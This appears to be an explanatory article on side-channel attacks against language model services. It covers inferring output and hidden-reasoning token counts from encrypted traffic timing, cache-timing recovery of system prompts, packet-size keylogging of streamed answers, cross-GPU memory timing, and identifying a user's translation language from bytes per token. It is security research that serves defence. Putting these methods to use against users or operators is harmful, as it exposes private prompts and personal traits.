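# Output length and reasoning time as side channels in language model services

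## What can an observer of an encrypted AI service see?

A side channel is an observable by-product of a computation, such as its duration, that carries information about secret data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, have one because longer answers take longer to generate. Encryption hides the words of a question and its answer, but does little to hide their size or when they crossed the network.

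Suppose two people in a café each send a question to the same chatbot. Someone watching the café's Wi-Fi can't read the questions or the answers, but can see that the first answer is complete after two seconds and the second after forty. If the second encrypted answer is much larger, the observer can guess that the second person got a much longer answer. If the two are about the same size, a better guess is that the second question was harder and the model spent most of the forty seconds on reasoning that it never sent, though the server may have just been busy. How reliable these guesses are depends on how a model produces text and on what exactly the observer can measure.

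### From seconds to tokens

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words ("tokenize" may be split into "token" and "ize"). The model usually reads more than the user typed, because the application's developer puts a system prompt before the user's message. This prompt contains task instructions, examples and safety rules, and the application normally hides it from users.

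The model first reads this whole prompt, working on many tokens in parallel. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, compares the writing stage to a programming loop that runs once per token. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, the paper that introduced the number of output tokens as a side channel, add that the time for each token stays roughly constant. That gives a simple model:

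response time ≈ network delay + time to read the prompt + token count × per-token time

Response time here means the time from sending the request to receiving the end of the answer. Token count is the number of tokens the model generates, and per-token time is the average time the service takes to generate each additional token. Microsoft gives its customers almost the same formula, but combines the network delay and the time spent reading the prompt into "time to first token".

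The last term is usually the largest. OpenAI's developer guide *Latency optimization* gives the rule of thumb that halving the output may cut the delay by about half, while halving the prompt may save only 1–5% unless the prompt is very long.

A reasoning model generates intermediate reasoning before its answer. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, this reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per request, with more for complex tasks than for simple ones. Customers pay for these tokens as output but cannot read them. They still belong in the token count because the model generates them like any others. They also delay the first token the user sees, so the time to first token can include a long period of reasoning.

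Many services stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as the model generates it. Streaming lets the user start reading sooner but doesn't change the total time.

In the café example, suppose the network takes 0.1 seconds, reading the prompt takes 0.4, and the service generates 50 tokens a second. These figures are invented but plausible. The 2-second response then contains about 75 tokens and the 40-second response about 1,975. If each visible answer is about 300 characters long, or roughly 75 tokens of English, about 1,900 tokens of the 40-second response were hidden reasoning.

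The weak point in estimating output length from response time is the assumed rate of 50 tokens a second. Microsoft warns its customers that a five-second response of 2,000 tokens is very different from a five-second response of 50, and tells them always to check the token count alongside the time. An outside observer can't see the token count and must find another way to determine the time per token, which varies with server load.

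### Four vantage points

Someone snooping on a café's network, an internet provider, or a government with access to the provider's lines can observe encrypted traffic. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that under TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. An observer can therefore still infer the sizes of messages and see when they are sent, which was enough in the paper's experiments to pick out conversations on a chosen topic. If the service streams its answer, the observer sees each piece arrive, and if each piece holds one token, counting the pieces gives the number of visible tokens without timing anything. If the service sends the answer whole, the observer can still measure the size of the request, the size of the answer and the time between them. Zhang and colleagues allow their network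 attacker only these three measurements in the harder version of the attack.

Hidden reasoning mostly appears on the network as a pause in traffic. But in the 2026 blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green noted that OpenAI and Anthropic send an encrypted copy of the raw reasoning to applications that make requests through their application programming interfaces (APIs). He also noted that this copy is larger when the model reasons more. An eavesdropper between the application and the provider should therefore see the reasoning as extra bytes as well as extra delay.

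An observer can also watch from inside the data centre. Cloud companies rent out the graphics processors (GPUs) in one machine to different customers, who share other parts of that machine. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an attacker on one GPU repeatedly time reads from its own area of the machine's main memory. When a language model on another GPU generated text, its continual writes to main memory slowed the attacker's reads. On one machine, reads that normally took 872 nanoseconds took about 6 nanoseconds longer. The slowdown lasted as long as the model was generating, so an attacker could use it to measure generation time.

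The attacker could rank answers by length almost perfectly from this alone, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and for some models could tell when the model had refused a request. Those results came under good conditions, with answer lengths fixed in advance. When the model could stop by itself, subject to a cap of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. On the three larger models, the attack worked from start to finish in six of nine attempts, and it could not separate requests that came a second or less apart. It also requires the victim to write steadily to main memory, which can happen when part of a model is kept there because it doesn't fit on the GPU. Against a production setup built on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the attacker did no better than chance. A busy commercial chatbot handling many requests at once therefore looks fairly safe from this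 method, but a firm running a model on one rented GPU of a shared machine looks less safe.

*PAGE404* (2026) reaches the same result by measuring delays in moving blocks of memory between devices. These delays show when Gemma 3, a small Google model, switches from reading the prompt to writing and when it finishes. The length test used twenty prompts, so it is a proof of concept, but it suggests that a neighbour can time a model by means other than main-memory contention.

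An ordinary user of a chat application can observe much less, only the visible answer and its timing. Because the requests are the user's own, the secrets at risk are the system prompt and anything else the application added to the conversation.

API customers get the most precise measurements and have little need to estimate token counts from response time. With each answer, OpenAI returns a usage record that gives the exact number of reasoning tokens. A sample record published with its announcement of prompt caching lists 2,006 prompt tokens, 1,920 of them from a cache, 300 generated tokens and no reasoning tokens. Some providers also return server-side timings, which contain no network delay. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) could read these timings in more than half of the services they tested, often from undocumented fields in the reply.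 The API customer is typically the developer who wrote the system prompt, so exact counts threaten secrets mainly when an application passes them on to its users or when some of the hidden text came from somebody else.

Observers can be passive or active. A passive observer watches someone else's traffic or resource use without altering it, but may prepare beforehand. Zhang and colleagues' attacker first opens an account and sends requests with known properties, 1,000 for each language in their translation experiment, to learn which lengths and times go with which property. This is called profiling, and it does not alter the victim's request. An active attacker sends requests chosen to make a secret affect length or time. In Green's example, a user asks the model to do an easy sum if a hidden bit is 0 and a laborious one if it is 1, then measures how long the response takes.

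### Signals that resemble token count

Researchers have found several other leaks in the same encrypted traffic, and surveys tend to list them together. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), for instance, sorts attacks on chatbots into inference timing, cache timing and remote "keylogging". The response-time formula helps distinguish them.

The keylogging attack uses the character size of each streamed token, so it does not depend on the formula. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, noticed that many chatbots sent every token in its own message, or resent the growing answer with one token added each time. Either way, an observer could work out the number of characters in each token from packet sizes. Many sentences can fit the same list of word lengths. For example, there are nearly 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ___ and a ___" with a four-letter and a five-letter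 noun. The researchers therefore trained a language model to translate sequences of lengths back into English, using the previous sentence as context and sample answers from the target chatbot as a guide to its style. They reconstructed 27% of the responses accurately and inferred the topic of 53%. OpenAI and Microsoft were among the vendors whose services had the leak before the researchers reported it. The attack works only when the answer is streamed and the size of each token can be measured separately. Total token count is a far coarser signal, but it is still available when the service sends the answer in one piece.

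A service may save work by keeping the intermediate results of reading a prompt and reusing them for later prompts that start the same way. This reuse, called a cache hit, shortens the reading time. If one customer has just sent "The quick brown fox jumps", another customer's "The quick brown fox runs" may get a faster first token, while "A quick brown fox jumps" will not. Real caches need longer shared openings than this. An attacker who shares the cache can therefore send guesses at another customer's prompt and see which get a fast response. If the attacker limits the answer to a single token, the measurement includes almost no writing time.

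Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) used such probes in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* to recover system prompts token by token, with 89% accuracy and an average of 111 queries per token. Gu and colleagues tested 17 API providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results. Caching is now routine. OpenAI enables it by default on the models that support it, though the company said when announcing the feature that different organisations do not share caches. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that, where caches are shared, the timing gap between hits and misses depends on prompt length, model size, GPU and load, and that lightly loaded servers are more exposed.

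Cache timing attacks don't rely on the length of the answer, and a defence against one kind of leak may not prevent the other. *Mirage* (2026), a defence against cache timing attacks, explicitly excludes token-count leakage and hardware side channels.

Optimisations that speed up the writing stage change the time per token. In the best-known, speculative decoding, a cheap method drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the draft in one pass and keeps the part consistent with its own predictions. Predictable text is accepted in larger batches, so generation speed depends on the content. McDonald and Bar Or credit Carlini and Nasr with showing that a network observer can exploit these changes in speed. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, reports that packet sizes and the boundaries between batches can identify a user's query with over 90% accuracy.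 It distinguishes this from a leak through elapsed time alone. Speculative decoding mostly makes it harder to estimate token counts from elapsed time, because two answers of the same length can take different times.

A provider can turn off a shared cache or speculative decoding if it accepts a slower service. Zhang and colleagues point out that it has no such option with token count, because these models generate text one token at a time.

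### Separation

A token count gives nothing away unless the secret shifts it, and by enough to stand out from ordinary variation. Separation puts a number on this. It is the difference between two groups' average lengths divided by the spread within each group, where spread means the standard deviation:

separation = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ spread within each group

Suppose a service writes 120 tokens on average when it rejects a loan application and 100 when it approves one, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. The averages are one standard deviation apart, a separation of 1. If the two outcomes are equally likely and the lengths are normally distributed, an observer who knows these figures does best by guessing rejection for any response longer than 110 tokens and approval otherwise. Each average is half a standard deviation from that threshold, so the observer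 is right about 69% of the time. If the standard deviation were 10, the separation would be 2 and the observer would be right about 84% of the time. At a separation of 0, the observer would be right only 50% of the time.

An observer can guess a secret more accurately when several requests share it. If the lengths vary independently, averaging them divides the spread by the square root of the number of requests. Nine requests raise the separation from 1 standard deviation to 3, and the accuracy of the guess from 69% to 93%. A language preference is much more exposed than a single decision because it stays the same from one request to the next.

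When rejections are rare, most alarms can be false even if balanced accuracy, the average of the shares identified correctly in each class, is high. Suppose only one application in a hundred is rejected and the separation is 2. The same line still catches 84% of rejections and clears 84% of approvals, so balanced accuracy is still 84%. But because there are so many more approvals, only about one alarm in twenty is a real rejection.

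Real output lengths are seldom normally distributed, and estimating token counts from timing adds error. If that error is as large as the spread within the groups, a separation of 1 drops to about 0.7, and the observer's accuracy falls from 69% to 64%.

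## How accurately does response time reveal the number of tokens?

The timing error depends mostly on how well the observer knows the server's speed. Suppose an answer is complete 4.4 seconds after the request, and the first token took 0.4 seconds. That leaves 4 seconds of writing. At 20 milliseconds per token, the model could write about 200 tokens in that time. But if the service was really running at 25 milliseconds per token, the answer has only about 160, and the observer's estimate is a quarter too high. The calculation is the response-time formula turned round:

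token count ≈ (response time − time to first token) ÷ per-token time

An error in the initial delay matters less than an error in the speed, which shifts every estimate by the same percentage. If the observer misjudges the 0.4-second delay by 0.1 seconds, the estimate is off by five tokens at 50 tokens per second, whatever the length of the answer. That is a large error for a 20-token answer but hardly matters for one of 2,000 tokens.

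With a reasoning model, subtracting the whole wait for the first visible token from the total response time would leave only the time taken to generate the visible answer. To count the hidden reasoning tokens as well, the observer should subtract only the network delay and the time to process the prompt. The observer can estimate both from requests that need no reasoning.

### Local models and GPT-4o

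Zhang and colleagues first checked the relation between response time and token count on their own computer with a single GPU. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if all the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The correlation was 1.000 for the translation model Tower, 0.990 and 0.989 for two other translation models, and 0.987 for Google's Gemma 2. It was only 0.370 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers timed over the internet.

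A linear relationship with the number of tokens accounts for about 97% of the variation in response time for Gemma 2 and 14% for GPT-4o, as measured by the squared correlation.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) supports the local result. It describes an assistant that runs on a company's own hardware and answers questions about railway regulations. The assistant's response time rose linearly with the length of the answer and had no significant correlation with the length of the prompt.

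Zhang and colleagues could only guess why GPT-4o was so much worse, and suggested speculative decoding, other optimisations, network congestion and interference from other customers' requests. They found that, excluding extreme values, GPT-4o's per-token time varied more than twofold, while network latency varied by about 30%. In the example above, if network delay made up half of the initial 0.4 seconds, a 30% change in it would move the estimate by three tokens. If the per-token time doubled, the same response time would correspond to 100 tokens instead of 200.

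### Measuring the server's speed with probes

If the server's speed keeps changing, an attacker can measure it at about the time of the victim's request. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker sends the same service a request every minute and measures the time to first token and the time per token. The attacker takes the median of each over five measurements from a five-minute window, so that a single unusual delay has little effect, and uses the two medians to convert the victim's response time into a token count. In their experiment, the attacker's requests came from the same city as the victim's but from a different network.

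They compared live probing with two simpler methods. One treats response time as proportional to token count and ignores everything else, and the other uses an average speed measured over a longer period. They judged each method by how well it served their attack on classification tasks, so the results don't show how many tokens the estimates were off by. Over five days, live probing did best on average. On the fifth day it raised the attack's success rate by 6%, but when the load was steady all three methods did about equally well.

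A probe measures the general speed of the service, but the victim's request may have run on a different machine. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) sent the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a request with either a very long prompt or one of 64 tokens, chosen at random, and sent short probes just before and just after it. They then tried to tell from the first-token times which prompt they had sent. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty, the request's own first-token time scored 0.997 at Anthropic, 0.793 at OpenAI and 0.992 at Google. The first-token times of the probes sent just after it scored within 0.01 of zero at all three.

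So on these services, one customer's request does not noticeably slow another's, even if it is very large and arrives at the same moment. A probe can presumably detect a slowdown across the whole service, but not one confined to the machine that handled the victim's request. Sun and Xiao measured only the time to first token, so the same may not hold for the speed at which the model generates the rest of the response.

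Averaging over many requests helps an attacker only with errors that differ from one request to the next. If the service is running 25% slow all afternoon, every estimate made that afternoon is 25% too high, and so is their average. Probes can remove that shared error, after which averaging can reduce the remaining error.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on self-hosted models, using response time in place of the exact token count made little difference on average to either of their attacks, one on translation and one on classification. These models handled one request at a time (a "batch size" of one), which helped the attacker because no other customer could slow them down. But the answers arrived whole, which denied the attacker the extra timing information in a streamed answer. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

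### Hosted services in 2025 and 2026

Later measurements show that some hosted services have far steadier response times than others. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same question to several commercial APIs once an hour for five days in July 2025, limiting the output to 512 tokens. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, hosted by Together AI, took between 6.5 and 449.9 seconds to respond. An observer who assumed a constant generation speed would estimate that the slowest answer was 69 times as long as the fastest.

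Response times varied less on the other services. The standard deviation was 36.8% of the average for GPT-4o and only 3.7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI sells a faster "priority" tier, which in a separate comparison cut GPT-4o's average response time from 9.39 to 5.08 seconds and the standard deviation from 26.1% to 15.9% of the average. Customers who pay for this tier therefore make the length of their answers easier to estimate.

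In the loan example from the previous section, rejections averaged 120 tokens and approvals 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and an observer with exact counts guessed right 69% of the time. The last column below shows how often the observer would guess right with a normally distributed timing error of the measured size. These are illustrative calculations, and no one ran this attack.

| Service measured by Bian and colleagues | Variation in response time at fixed length | Correct guesses in the loan example |
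|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.7% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, priority tier | 15.9% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, standard tier, compared with priority | 26.1% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, standard tier, five-day test | 36.8% | 59% |

An attacker with live probes should do somewhat better than this, because part of the variation over several days is slow drift. Still, at GPT-4o's level of noise, a single response reveals little about a difference of 20 tokens. Larger differences are easier to detect. When Bian and colleagues varied the output from 64 to 1,024 tokens, response times tended to rise with length on the services they tested, including GPT-4o, though with some scatter.

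Zhang and colleagues' correlation of 0.370 depends on how much the answers differ in length as well as on the noise. Suppose the server's speed varies by 37%, about the figure for GPT-4o in the five-day test. By the same arithmetic, the correlation between length and time is about 0.37 if the lengths of the answers vary by only 15% around their average, but about 0.81 if they vary by 60%. Response time may therefore still help tell a short answer from a very long one, despite the low correlation.

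At least one hosted service looks much more predictable. In *The Real Cost of Context*, Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026) timed Mistral's API with prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and answers of 500 to 2,000. After they subtracted their estimate of network latency, an equation based on prompt and answer length accounted for 98.7% of the variation in computing time. This figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 14%. The prompts varied twentyfold and the answers only fourfold, so much of the variation in time probably came from the prompts. The researchers also knew both lengths, while an observer has to infer the answer's length from the time.

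In their equation, the time per output token depends on the length of the prompt, so a probe with a short prompt measures the wrong speed for a victim who has submitted a long report. An eavesdropper can see the size of the upload and allow for it, but can't see any text that the application adds on its own servers.

The observer also needs to know which company is running the model, because anyone can download an open-weight model and many companies offer the same one as a service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found wide differences in speed between services running the same model in the last quarter of 2025. The data came from AI Ping, a company that routes requests between these services and employs several of the authors. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routed requests ran about 90% faster on average than requests sent to DeepSeek itself. An observer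 who assumed DeepSeek's own speed would estimate only a little over half the tokens in a typical routed answer.

Speeds at a single company also change over time. Several models in the same data ran faster in their last observed week than in their first. Demand followed a daily cycle, lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning and highest between 3 and 4 in the afternoon, Beijing time. A measured speed may be out of date within hours, which is a good reason to probe every few minutes.

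*TimeStampEval* (2025) reports results for reasoning models on an easier and a harder version of a text-search task. Between the easier and harder versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reasoning token count rose from 566 to 802 and its average response time rose from 5.2 to 7.3 seconds, or about 9 milliseconds per additional token. Gemini 2.5 Pro also took about 9 milliseconds per additional token, and Flash-Lite took about 8.

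GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did not fit this pattern. Its median reasoning token count rose from 704 to 832, but its average response time rose only from 12.1 to 12.3 seconds, or less than 2 milliseconds per additional token. The model can hardly have been that fast, since it would then have finished all 832 tokens in under two seconds. More likely, something else that affected response time, such as server load, offset the time added by the extra reasoning. An observer comparing the two average times would have seen almost no sign of the extra 128 tokens. These figures are rough because they compare median token counts with average times.

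### Batching, speculative decoding and streaming

Commercial servers usually process a batch of requests in each GPU step. Sun and Xiao explain that all the work in a step starts and finishes together, and the duration of each step therefore depends on what other customers have sent. A request being answered normally gains one token per step, so longer answers still take longer. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues expect the link between time and token count to hold under batching, though their self-hosted tests did not include it.

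Speculative decoding distorts the estimate more, because one step can then produce several tokens. If each step takes 20 milliseconds, 4 seconds of generation is 200 steps, which produce 200 tokens if the large model rejects every draft and 500 if each step yields 2.5 tokens on average. Predictable text yields more tokens per step, so a probe corrects for this only if its answer is about as predictable as the victim's. *NetEcho* (2025) reports that DeepSeek uses a related method, multi-token prediction, in production.

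Streaming lets the observer measure the writing speed from the victim's own answer instead of from a probe. But the number of streamed pieces may not equal the number of tokens, because services may send tokens in batches, as McDonald and Bar Or point out. If each piece contains three tokens, the number of pieces is a third of the number of tokens. The observer can correct for this by profiling the service beforehand, provided the batches have a regular size.

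When a reasoning model streams its answer, an observer can also estimate the number of hidden reasoning tokens. Suppose the first visible token arrives after 8.4 seconds and the rest follow at 20 milliseconds each. If the network and the prompt account for 0.4 seconds, the other 8 seconds are enough for about 400 reasoning tokens. This assumes that the model generates reasoning tokens at the same speed as visible ones and that the request didn't wait in a queue.

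### Timing from a neighbouring GPU

Song and colleagues avoided network noise by running their attack from a second GPU in the victim's machine and timing reads from the main memory that the two GPUs share. Before a GPU can write to this memory, a translation unit has to convert the address the GPU uses into a physical one, which it looks up in tables that are also in main memory. A model that spreads its writes over many parts of memory causes many of these lookups, which appear to compete with the attacker's reads and slow them down. The slowdown disappeared when the researchers turned address translation off and returned when they turned it back on.

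To estimate answer lengths, the attacker times reads continuously and notes when they slow down relative to recent reads and when they recover. The time in between is the duration of one answer. The attacker learns how duration relates to length from one run of the victim's model, then applies that relationship to a new run. The 6-nanosecond slowdown on the workstation described earlier was too small for estimating token counts. The length results come from a larger server, where the signal was stronger.

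When answer lengths were fixed in advance, the rank correlation between estimated and true length on that server ranged from 0.95 to 0.998 across five models from three families. The attacker could therefore sort the answers from shortest to longest, but rank correlation doesn't measure how far off the individual estimates were. For most models, duration was no better than a cruder measure of the victim's GPU activity at the easier task of sorting answers into short, medium and long.

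The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the models could end their answers naturally, partly because of the test's design. Only about a third of the answers ended naturally, and the rest all stopped at the 256-token limit, so they tied in length. Tiny timing differences put the tied answers in an arbitrary order, which lowers the correlation even if the timing is otherwise perfect. With two-thirds of the answers tied, the highest expected correlation is about 0.84. The attack therefore did better on natural endings than the drop suggests.

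The detector had more trouble separating one answer from the next. In the three of nine runs that failed, it merged several answers into one or split single answers into pieces. When the model handled two requests at a time, the detector found only two periods of activity in a series of sixty requests. The signal was also strong enough only when other work was loading the memory, though an attacker can create that load with some effort.

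In the production test, Song and colleagues ran vLLM with LMCache, a program that moves saved results of prompt reading into main memory. The attacker did no better than chance. In all four configurations, including one with 48 requests at once, the attacker could not even tell whether the model was active. The writes to memory came in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, and the average amount of writing was low.

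The choice of serving program probably matters less than how the operator uses main memory. When the researchers kept part of the model in main memory, SGLang, another widely used serving program, wrote there almost continuously, and the attacker ranked the answers by length with a correlation of 0.996 to the true order. But the researchers ran the two programs on different machines, so the hardware may explain some of the difference.

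## Can response length reveal which language a user is using?

An eavesdropper can infer the language of an encrypted answer from its token count and its size in bytes, because the number of bytes per token differs between languages. Zhang and colleagues used this to work out which language people were translating into. The token count alone isn't enough. Although the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, a long English answer can have as many tokens as a short Korean one.

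### Why some languages take more tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens for a model. Developers usually build its vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large collection of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If most of the text is English, most of the merges are English too. For example, "t" and "h" become "th", then "the", and common English words end up with their own tokens. A language that is rare in the collection gets few merges, so its words break into short pieces. Some tokenizers have no token for a rare character and encode it as separate bytes, so a single character can take three tokens.

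A larger vocabulary reduces the number of tokens needed for text in a given language only if it includes tokens for that language. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3's tokenizer splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four tokens and DeepSeek V3's splits it into eight, although both have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens.

The differences used to be very large. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) found that ChatGPT's tokenizer needed up to five times as many tokens for Telugu and Georgian, probably because its training text was mainly in English and other languages that use Latin script. Another 2023 study, by Petrov and colleagues, found a difference of 15 times in the worst case among the tokenizers it covered.

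Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap for many languages. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens in 2,009 English sentences and their translations into the languages of India. Hindi took 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, and 1.57 times as many with the one OpenAI has used since GPT-4o. The ratio for Odia fell from 12.5 to 5.0, but the ratio for Santali, written in its own Ol Chiki script, rose from 12.8 to 13.7.

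Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, compared seven tokenizers from widely used 2026 models. French took 31% to 58% more tokens than English, and Chinese ranged from 5% fewer to 40% more. Khmer took 2.4 times as many tokens as English with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer and 14.3 times as many with Mistral's. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3.5, which handles several languages better than Qwen3 did but still splits non-Latin scripts more finely than English.

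### Bytes per token

Languages also differ in how many bytes they need. Nearly all software stores text in the UTF-8 encoding. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024) explain in *A Bit of a Problem* that UTF-8 uses one byte for a plain Latin letter and two or more for every character in a non-Latin script. They found that Burmese text takes about 5.1 times as many bytes as English text with the same content. Chinese characters also take several bytes each, but a Chinese sentence needs fewer characters.

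Zhang and colleagues combine the two differences into two measurements for each translation:

bytes per token = output bytes ÷ output tokens

output-to-input ratio = output bytes ÷ input bytes

Both are ratios, so they stay roughly the same whether the user translates a sentence or a page.

Suppose a user submits a 150-byte English sentence, and its translation takes 180 bytes in either of two languages. If the tokenizer splits the first translation into 45 tokens and the second into 90, they average 4 and 2 bytes per token. An observer could not tell them apart by the output-to-input ratio, which is 1.2 for both. A third language might also average 4 bytes per token but need 285 bytes for the same sentence. An observer could distinguish it from the other two by its ratio of 1.9.

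An attacker who can't count the tokens can use time instead, by profiling each language in bytes per second. At 20 milliseconds per token, the model writes the first translation in 0.9 seconds and the second in 1.8, which is 200 bytes per second for the first language and 100 for the second. If the server slows to 25 milliseconds per token, the first language drops to 160 bytes per second, still closer to its own profile than to the other. At 40 milliseconds, it drops to 100 and matches the second language's profile. GPT-4o's per-token time varied by more than that, so an attacker targeting it would have to keep measuring its speed.

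A tokenizer that gives every language the same number of tokens would not remove this signal, because the number of bytes would still differ. Letters in Hindi's script take three bytes each, so a Hindi translation has very roughly two and a half times as many bytes as the English original. GPT-4's tokenizer splits the translation into 4.78 times as many tokens as the original, which gives Hindi about half as many bytes per token as English. GPT-4o's tokenizer produces only 1.57 times as many tokens, which gives Hindi about 1.6 times as many bytes per token as English. The newer tokenizer makes Hindi much cheaper to use, but Hindi's bytes per token still differ greatly from English's.

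A better tokenizer weakens the signal for languages in Latin script. In the news articles Serval used, the French text was 18% longer than the English. It also took 33% more tokens per character than the English with Llama 3's tokenizer, but only 15% more with OpenAI's.

### The translation attack

People mostly use translation services to translate into a language they read well. Zhang and colleagues point out that this language often goes with a person's nationality or ethnicity, and they argue that European data protection law obliges services to keep the language private. The attacker they consider knows that the victim is using a translation service and knows the source language, but doesn't know the target language.

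The attacker first profiles the service by having it translate 1,000 English sentences into each candidate language. The sentences come from FLORES, a public collection of sentences professionally translated into many languages. For each translation, the attacker records the bytes per token and the output-to-input ratio. The attacker then fits a two-dimensional Gaussian model, a bell curve with a centre and a spread in each direction, to the 1,000 pairs of values for each language.

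Then the attacker watches the victim make up to 50 requests and builds a similar model from those. The last step is to find the language whose profile is most like the victim's. Zhang and colleagues measure likeness by the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. For two one-dimensional bell curves with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

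distance = (difference between the averages)² ÷ 4(s₁² + s₂²) + ½ ln[(s₁² + s₂²) ÷ 2s₁s₂]

The first part grows as the averages move apart, and the second grows as the spreads become less alike. In the example above, suppose both languages have a standard deviation of 0.5 bytes per token. If the victim's translations average 3.8 bytes per token with the same spread, their distance is 0.02 from the language that averages 4 and 1.62 from the language that averages 2, so the attacker picks the former.

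Zhang and colleagues tried this on three translation models. Tower is Meta's Llama 2 with extra training in ten languages and the same vocabulary. M2M100 covers 100 languages and MBart50 covers 50, and both have vocabularies built for multilingual use from the start. The victim's sentences came from a separate part of FLORES.

For the remote version, the researchers put the models on a rented server in Oregon and sent requests from Ohio. They measured the network delay with a ping, subtracted it from the response time, and used what was left in place of the token count. Replacing the count with time made almost no difference to the average precision, which is the share of the attacker's guesses that were right:

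| Model | Languages to choose from | Random guessing | With true token counts | With remote timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 9 | 11% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| M2M100 | 12 | 8% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| MBart50 | 12 | 8% | 80.6% | 81.3% |

Timing can't really be better than the true count, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gains to measurement error. Only German on M2M100 had a large drop, of 14.2 percentage points.

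### Which languages the attacker could identify

The averages conceal a wide range. These are the results for each language with remote timing:

| Target language | Tower | M2M100 | MBart50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Russian | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Hindi | not supported | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Arabic | not supported | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Japanese | not supported | 98.5% | 99.7% |
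| Korean | 100.0% | 60.4% | 77.6% |
| French | 90.7% | 83.4% | 100.0% |
| Dutch | 97.0% | 45.4% | 87.7% |
| Portuguese | 72.8% | 75.3% | 34.0% |
| Italian | 73.4% | 38.7% | 50.3% |
| Spanish | 51.8% | 63.5% | 67.8% |
| German | 63.1% | 44.0% | 58.8% |

Every language with a non-Latin script except Korean was easy to identify. For the six languages in Latin script, average accuracy was 75% on Tower, 58% on M2M100 and 66% on MBart50. That is still far better than chance, but an eavesdropper trying to tell a Spanish speaker from an Italian speaker will often be wrong.

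Token counts help explain this. In *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) ran 1,997 news sentences and their translations through the tokenizer of the original LLaMA, whose vocabulary Llama 2 and therefore Tower inherited. An average sentence took 30.5 tokens in English, 61.4 in Chinese and 98.2 in Korean, and about half of the Chinese and Korean tokens were single bytes. Spanish took 42.0, German 42.6 and French 44.2, which are too close to distinguish the languages well. Zhang and colleagues say the attacker sometimes mistook one Romance language for another. German, though not a Romance language, takes about as many tokens as Spanish on this tokenizer, which may be why the attack also did badly on German.

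Russian took 50.5 tokens, not many more than French. It is easy to identify mainly because of its byte count. Cyrillic letters take two bytes each, so a Russian translation has many more bytes than the English original.

How well an attacker can identify a language from response length depends heavily on the tokenizer. The attacker always identified Korean on Tower, where it takes about twice as many tokens as the other languages. On M2M100, whose vocabulary is more balanced across languages, only 60.4% of the guesses were right.

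When the victim translated from French instead of English, average precision on Tower rose to 92.0%, and with Spanish as the source it rose to 93.3%. Roughly half of the gain with Spanish came from the change in target languages, because English, which the attacker always identified, replaced Spanish, the hardest target. On the eight target languages common to the English and Spanish tests, precision rose from about 87% to 93%. With Russian as the source, overall precision fell to 77.7%.

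### Watching more than one request

The results so far come from an attacker who watched 50 requests. On Tower, with exact token counts, average precision rose with the number of requests:

| Requests observed | Average precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% |
| 10 | 66.3% |
| 30 | 76.5% |
| 50 | 82.5% |

Guessing the language from a single translation already works more than four times as well as random guessing. But a sentence full of names or numbers can have an unusual number of bytes per token in any language, and these irregularities cancel out only over many sentences.

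Averaging over 50 requests makes even a small difference between languages useful. If two languages are half a standard deviation apart, an attacker choosing between them is right about 60% of the time after one request and 96% of the time after 50. If the attacker still confuses two languages after 50 requests, either their averages must be almost the same or the profiles don't quite fit the victim's sentences. Observing more requests would slowly help separate languages with similar averages, but it wouldn't correct for profiles that don't fit.

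People who translate regularly probably send 50 requests in the same language pair eventually. The attacker has to know that the requests all come from the same person, which is easy on a home connection and harder when a whole office shares one address. A professional translator who works in several languages would also make the average unreliable.

### What else the attack relies on

The attacker needs to know the source language because the output-to-input ratio alone doesn't identify the target language. A ratio of 1 could come from translating French into Spanish or English into Dutch.

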